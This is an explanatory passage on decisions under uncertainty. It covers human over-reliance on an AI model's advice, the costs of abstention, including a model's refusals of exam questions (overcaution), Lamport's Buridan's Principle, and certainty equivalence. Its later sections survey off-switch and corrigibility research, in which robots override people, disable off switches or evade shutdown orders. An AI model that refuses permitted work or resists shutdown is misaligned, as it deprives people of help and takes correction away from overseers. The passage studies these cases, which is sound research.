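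In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without the model or any money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 and they were right 28% of the time, so average confidence nearly matched accuracy. With the model, average confidence rose to 75.9, but only 10% of answers were right.

Small payments helped a little. In the third experiment, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With the model available, the payments raised the share of declined answers from 2% to 8% and the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. But people with the same payments and no model declined 41% of the time. At these rates, the average person would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the model and 36 cents with it. In the last experiment, the model's advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and people were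 just as reluctant to decline.

Because the questions were chosen to defeat the model, the fall in accuracy does not show how AI advice affects accuracy in general. Stronger models got most of the questions right when Marcoccia and colleagues tried them, and it would be sensible for people to decline less often if their adviser were reliable. The researchers did not test that case. They also did not compare the model with a human adviser or a search engine, so any confident source might have the same effect. Capraro told IBM that people usually move only partway towards another person's advice, whereas these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The experiments did not test whether warnings or links to sources would help.

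### What abstaining loses

A system can avoid every error by never answering, but Kate Soule, who manages IBM's language models, notes in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model which replies "I don't know" to everything "is not very useful either". The model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every question.

Even a well-trained model withholds many correct answers. In the mathematics experiment, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34.4% of problems, and its share of correct answers was about 26 percentage points lower than that of the copy trained without a penalty. If their abilities were otherwise similar, about three in four of the withheld answers would have been right. Withholding them is still the better choice under the rule, because 75% is below the 91% threshold that a penalty of 10 implies. But a student who wanted homework help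 would have been better off with the answers.

Refusals to prevent misuse can also deprive people of help. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the company Vals AI of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block some questions on sensitive subjects. When an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable refused, the pair scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the second-best result. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. These were exam questions, so the refusals were presumably almost all false alarms. The score over the whole test suite fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. A system's average can therefore stay almost the same even if refusals make it nearly useless to a chemist.

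A system could instead answer and add a warning. Users would still get the information, but frequent warnings become less effective, as they did for pilots who came to doubt collision alerts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* suggests withholding doubtful answers from users who disregard such warnings.

The right penalty depends on what happens after the model abstains. Questions that Fable refused went to another model, which answered many of them correctly. If a nurse on a night shift asks about a drug dose and gets "I don't know", the nurse may be able to call a pharmacist. If nobody is available, the nurse still has to choose a dose, possibly with less information than the model had.

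## Mathematical results on certainty and delay

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued in *Buridan's Principle* (1984) that a system can't always decide by its deadline, even if it stops checking, although designers usually assume otherwise. Pilots and driverless cars have to choose in time, and so does a nurse who gets no answer from a model.

### The ass, the hay and the railway crossing

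The name comes from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and the old problem of an ass that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

The bales are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the ass starts at one of them or somewhere in between. If it starts at a bale, it stays there and eats. Lamport assumes that the ass, as a physical system, is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in its starting point makes only a tiny change in where it is at any given time. As the starting point moves from 0 to 1, the ass's position after an hour must therefore take every value in between. So for some range of starting points, the ass is still between the bales after an hour. The same argument applies to a day, or to the time an ass takes to starve.

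Lamport's general principle is that nothing can be guaranteed to make a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuously varying input. His example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing with no gate and then either crosses or waits for the train. A driver who arrives well before the train will be on the far side when it comes, and one who arrives after it will be on the near side. By continuity, some arrival time in between puts the car on the track as the train reaches it, and because the track has width, so does a small range of times around it. In practice, such a driver starts to cross, has second thoughts, and switches between the brake and the accelerator.

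The usual suggestion, that the driver stop when unsure, doesn't solve the problem, because deciding whether he is unsure is another yes-or-no decision on the same continuous input. A time limit has the same weakness. If a robotaxi is to go ahead alone when no answer arrives within 20 seconds, its software must decide whether an answer at almost exactly 20 seconds counts. Random disturbance doesn't help either. It prevents almost anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but a ball that happens to land near the balance point is as likely to be nudged towards it as away.

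Near-ties seldom last, though. Suppose an ass between two bales of hay drifts towards the nearer one, and its distance from the midpoint doubles every minute. After n minutes, only 1/2ⁿ of the starting points leave it undecided, which is about one in a thousand after ten minutes and less than one in a billion billion after an hour. A driver has only seconds to decide. If a driver's leaning towards one choice doubles every second, one in 32 of the drivers who arrive in the doubtful range will still be undecided after five seconds.

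Stopping can make indecision much less dangerous. If a tree stands in the middle of the road, a driver who has to pass it at full speed will hit it from some starting positions. A driver who can slow down and stop will never hit it, but may sit in front of it for a long time. Aircraft can't stop, and Lamport shows that an aircraft that must fly past a stationary balloon will hit it from some starting positions, even though the pilot can steer up, down, left or right. The proof assumes that an aircraft starting far enough to one side passes on that side.

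### How circuits make the risk tiny

Computers face the same problem whenever they respond to an outside device. Before each instruction, the computer must decide whether the device has raised a signal. A reading of 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", but if the computer checks while the signal is changing, it may find 2.5 volts. Some of its circuits may then read "no" and others "yes", with unpredictable results. According to Lamport, engineers overlooked this for years because they did not believe their circuits could produce a value halfway between "no" and "yes", and some computers probably failed once or twice a week as a result.

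Engineers now give the circuit more time to settle. For example, the computer can decide whether to respond after the third instruction from now instead of after the current one. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. Suppose a computer gets a million outside signals a second, one in a thousand leaves the circuit undecided, and each nanosecond of waiting cuts the chance that it is still undecided tenfold. The circuit then fails 100 times a second with a wait of one nanosecond, about once in four months with ten, and about once in three billion years with twenty.

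This wait is unusual because it is useful even though it brings in no new evidence. Either answer would do, since it hardly matters whether the computer responds one instruction sooner or later. A computer could also wait until the decision is made, but most computers run on a fixed clock. A computer that waited this way would hang if a component lost the signal that the decision was ready.

A system can escape the principle by ignoring its input. A driver who always waits for the next train to pass never hesitates, but he will sit at the crossing for an hour when the track is clear. He acts as if he were certain, since nothing he sees can change what he does. The other way to escape is to respond by degrees instead of making a yes-or-no choice, as a car does when it brakes gently for an object it can't identify. A system that makes a yes-or-no choice from a continuous input can make long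 hesitation extremely rare, but nobody can guarantee that it will never happen.

The result depends on the assumption that physical systems are continuous, which Lamport defends but does not prove in general. An experiment cannot confirm that a decision might take forever, because even a circuit that takes a week to decide might always finish within a year. Engineers can conclude from the result that a decision may occasionally take far longer than they expect.

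Lamport calls it an open question whether this effect has killed anyone at a railway crossing. Investigators who have never heard of it are unlikely to blame it. In notes on the paper's history, he suspects it does cause serious accidents. The journal *Science* rejected the paper after one reviewer wondered whether it was an elaborate joke, and it finally appeared in 2012.

### Acting on the best estimate

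Under some conditions, a system that can adjust the strength of its response should not do less just because it is uncertain. Herbert Simon proved this in 1956, and Henri Theil generalised the result in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957).

*Certainty equivalence* means that the best action under uncertainty is the same as if every uncertain quantity were equal to its average. It holds when three conditions are met:

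- The result changes in proportion to the action.
- The loss is the square of the distance from the target.
- The uncertainty only adds a random amount to the result, and the action does not affect that amount.

Take a made-up case in which a doctor estimates that a patient's blood pressure is 10 points too high. Each milligram of a drug lowers it by exactly 1 point. Errors in the estimate and random drift in the patient's pressure together have a variance of 25. For a dose of u milligrams, the expected loss is

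(10 − u)² + 25.

The dose doesn't affect the 25, so the doctor should give 10 milligrams, which makes the first term zero. This is the same dose the doctor would give if the estimate were perfect, although the uncertainty makes the expected result worse.

This supports acting decisively on an uncertain estimate, but a second reading can still be worth taking. For example, a reading that reduced the variance from 25 to 9 would lower the expected loss by 16.

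Acting as if the estimate were true also differs from being certain of it. Theil's theorem covers only the first action in a series, and each later action uses the information available by then. A doctor following the theorem might give the full dose today and lower it tomorrow after a new reading, but would not ignore that reading.

Emergencies usually break the condition on losses. In the earlier warning example, a miss lost 100 and a false alarm lost 5. If the probability of danger is 10%, the best single guess is that there is none. A system that acted on that guess would hold back and lose 10 on average, while one that gave the warning would lose 4.5. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, proved that certainty equivalence still holds approximately when the loss isn't quadratic, provided that the functions involved are smooth. That is little help with yes-or-no choices,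 such as whether to brake or fire a missile.

### When the effect of the action is uncertain

The drug in the example had a known effect. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the economist William Brainard studied actions whose effects are uncertain, and found that the best policy could then differ greatly from the best policy under certainty.

Suppose half of patients don't respond to the drug, while the other half respond at 2 points per milligram. The average effect is still 1 point per milligram, and the standard deviation is also 1. The doctor can't tell beforehand which patients will respond.

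With the full dose of 10 milligrams, patients who don't respond stay 10 points too high, and the others end up 10 points too low. The loss is 100 in every case, the same as with no drug. With 5 milligrams, patients who don't respond stay 10 points too high, but the others reach the target exactly, so the average loss is 50.

In general, let G be the gap, m the average effect of each unit of action, and s the standard deviation of that effect. For an action of size u, the expected loss is

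(G − mu)² + s²u².

The first term falls as the action approaches the full correction, and the second rises with the square of the action. The total is smallest at

u = mG / (m² + s²).

The table gives the best dose for a gap of 10 and an average effect of 1.

| Standard deviation of the effect | Best dose | Loss with best dose | Loss with full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
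| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 400 |

Doing nothing always loses 100. If the doctor could give only the full dose or none, the full dose would be better only when the standard deviation of the effect was smaller than its average.

The calculation determines the size of the dose, not its timing. The doctor can give the half dose at once and see how the patient responds. If the patient's pressure drops by 10 points, the treatment is finished. If it doesn't change, the drug doesn't work for this patient, and the doctor can try another. A full dose would have revealed just as much, but it would have left half the patients 10 points too low. A small first action is therefore a way to deliberate while acting, as long as there is time for a second one.

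Central banks also don't know exactly how strongly a change in interest rates will affect inflation. In *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, Batini, Martin and Salmon (1999) derive the same formula for an interest rate and explain that a larger move brings expected inflation closer to its target but makes actual inflation harder to predict. A cautious bank closes only part of the gap and has to move again in the next period, which economists call gradualism.

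The advice to do less has exceptions, some of which Brainard noted. For example, if the effect tends to be strongest when the gap is largest, the best action is larger than the formula gives.

*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a paper from Australia's central bank, found that uncertainty can call for a stronger response to most kinds of economic shock, mainly because nobody knows how long a shock will last. For example, suppose a gap left alone is equally likely to vanish or to double by the next period, and the loss is the square of the gap. A gap of 5 will still be 5 on average, but its expected loss in the next period is 50, instead of the 25 it would be if the gap were certain to stay at 5. Fires and epidemics behave more like this gap than like a patient's steady blood pressure.

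Batini and colleagues found it hard to draw a general lesson. They thought doubt about the effect of an action, or about the current state of the economy, would probably justify a smaller response, but doubt about whether the whole model was right could justify a larger one.

### The off-switch game

In all these examples, the same system judges the situation and acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine should leave the final decision to a person. A machine built to achieve a goal normally has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

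In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot tries to do what is best for the person, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it, yielding U, or switches the robot off, yielding 0.

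Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a person who never errs, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on the value of information, with the person's choice as the evidence.

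Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Waiting yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 from allowing good actions, minus 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 from allowing bad ones, which comes to 4. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
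| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the robot's confidence is p and the person's error rate is e, acting yields 10(2p − 1) and deferring yields 10(p − e). Acting is better when p > 1 − e, so the robot defers only when its confidence is below the person's accuracy. At 95% confidence, it overrides someone who is right 80% of the time.

That is the right choice if 95% is the true figure. If the true figure is 60%, the robot gets 2 on average by acting when it could have had 4 by deferring. Its calculation still gives 9 for acting and 7.5 for deferring, so it cannot detect the mistake from the arithmetic. A robot that makes the opposite error, putting the probability at 60% when it is really 95%, defers and gets 7.5 instead of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident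 one will be ineffective. In their simulations, the robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

A completely certain robot gains nothing by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, even if that person's judgment is perfect, and it loses whenever the person makes a mistake. It will therefore accept the off switch only if it believes the person never makes mistakes.

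However, not everyone should be able to switch a system off. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it.

Larger stakes make deferring more attractive. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, the robot in the example should defer to the same fallible person until it is about 97.6% confident. Delays reduce the benefit of deferring. If waiting for the person reduces the result by 2, the robot at 60% confidence does equally well whether it acts or defers. In San Francisco, the wait for Waymo's staff grew with each car that requested help.

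*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. But the original game has a single round, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch first, learn what it needs, and then decide.

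### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side some private information. They found that even a robot that shares the goals of the perfectly rational person it is helping should sometimes act without asking.

In the example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the result of running the code in each case, and not running it yields 0.

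| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code the assistant has. On version 1.0 the code yields −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it yields +2, so the user agrees. Over both versions, the average result is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs the older code immediately and asks only about the newer code. The older code yields +3 or −1. With the newer code, a user on version 1.0 refuses, which yields 0, and a user on version 2.0 agrees, which yields +5. The average of the four results is 7/4.

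If the assistant could also tell the user which code it had, the user would agree only in the two good cases, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can safely make the decision alone. But giving the person more information, giving the robot less, or letting them exchange limited messages can each make the robot defer less often in the best joint plan, although more information or communication never makes the expected result worse.

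A designer who wants a robot to keep its off switch may therefore have to accept a lower average result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a version of this game, a small set of reward functions is enough to guarantee that a robot accepts correction, without relying on uncertainty alone. One part of the method checks whether the off switch still works.

### Obedience and wrong models

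Pressing an off switch is one kind of order, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies orders in general. A driverless car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants and then does what seems best. If the person sometimes gives mistaken orders, the second robot does better, provided that its model of the person is right. It must sometimes disobey to do so, because a robot that always obeys can't do better than its orders.

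Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose model of a person's preferences was wrong. The person cared about ten features of each action, and the model left some out or added irrelevant ones. A robot whose model had extra features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model was missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to give the model too many features rather than too few.

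They also proposed a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and tests whether its model would have led it to follow them. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot can be wrong in ways that its own uncertainty does not cover. In Carey's example, the robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. However, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus belongs. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

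This loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, and even a gain of 2 in all the other cases would not make up for it. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. The robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, as the off-switch game requires, but it assigns zero probability to its formula being wrong. It is certain in the sense that no order can change its action.

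A programming error can also get past the check that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then choose the bad action every time. Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain of learning what people want.

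Carey found that the outcome in the example improves if the robot must obey a shutdown order whatever its calculations imply. The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can choose a route on which the person cannot give the order, it will take that route and cause the loss of 50 again. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would otherwise have expected works only if avoiding the switch has some small drawback for the robot.

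Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to remove it, even when much of its other software is wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve the person's interests, which is hard to build. The paper offers a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept changes.
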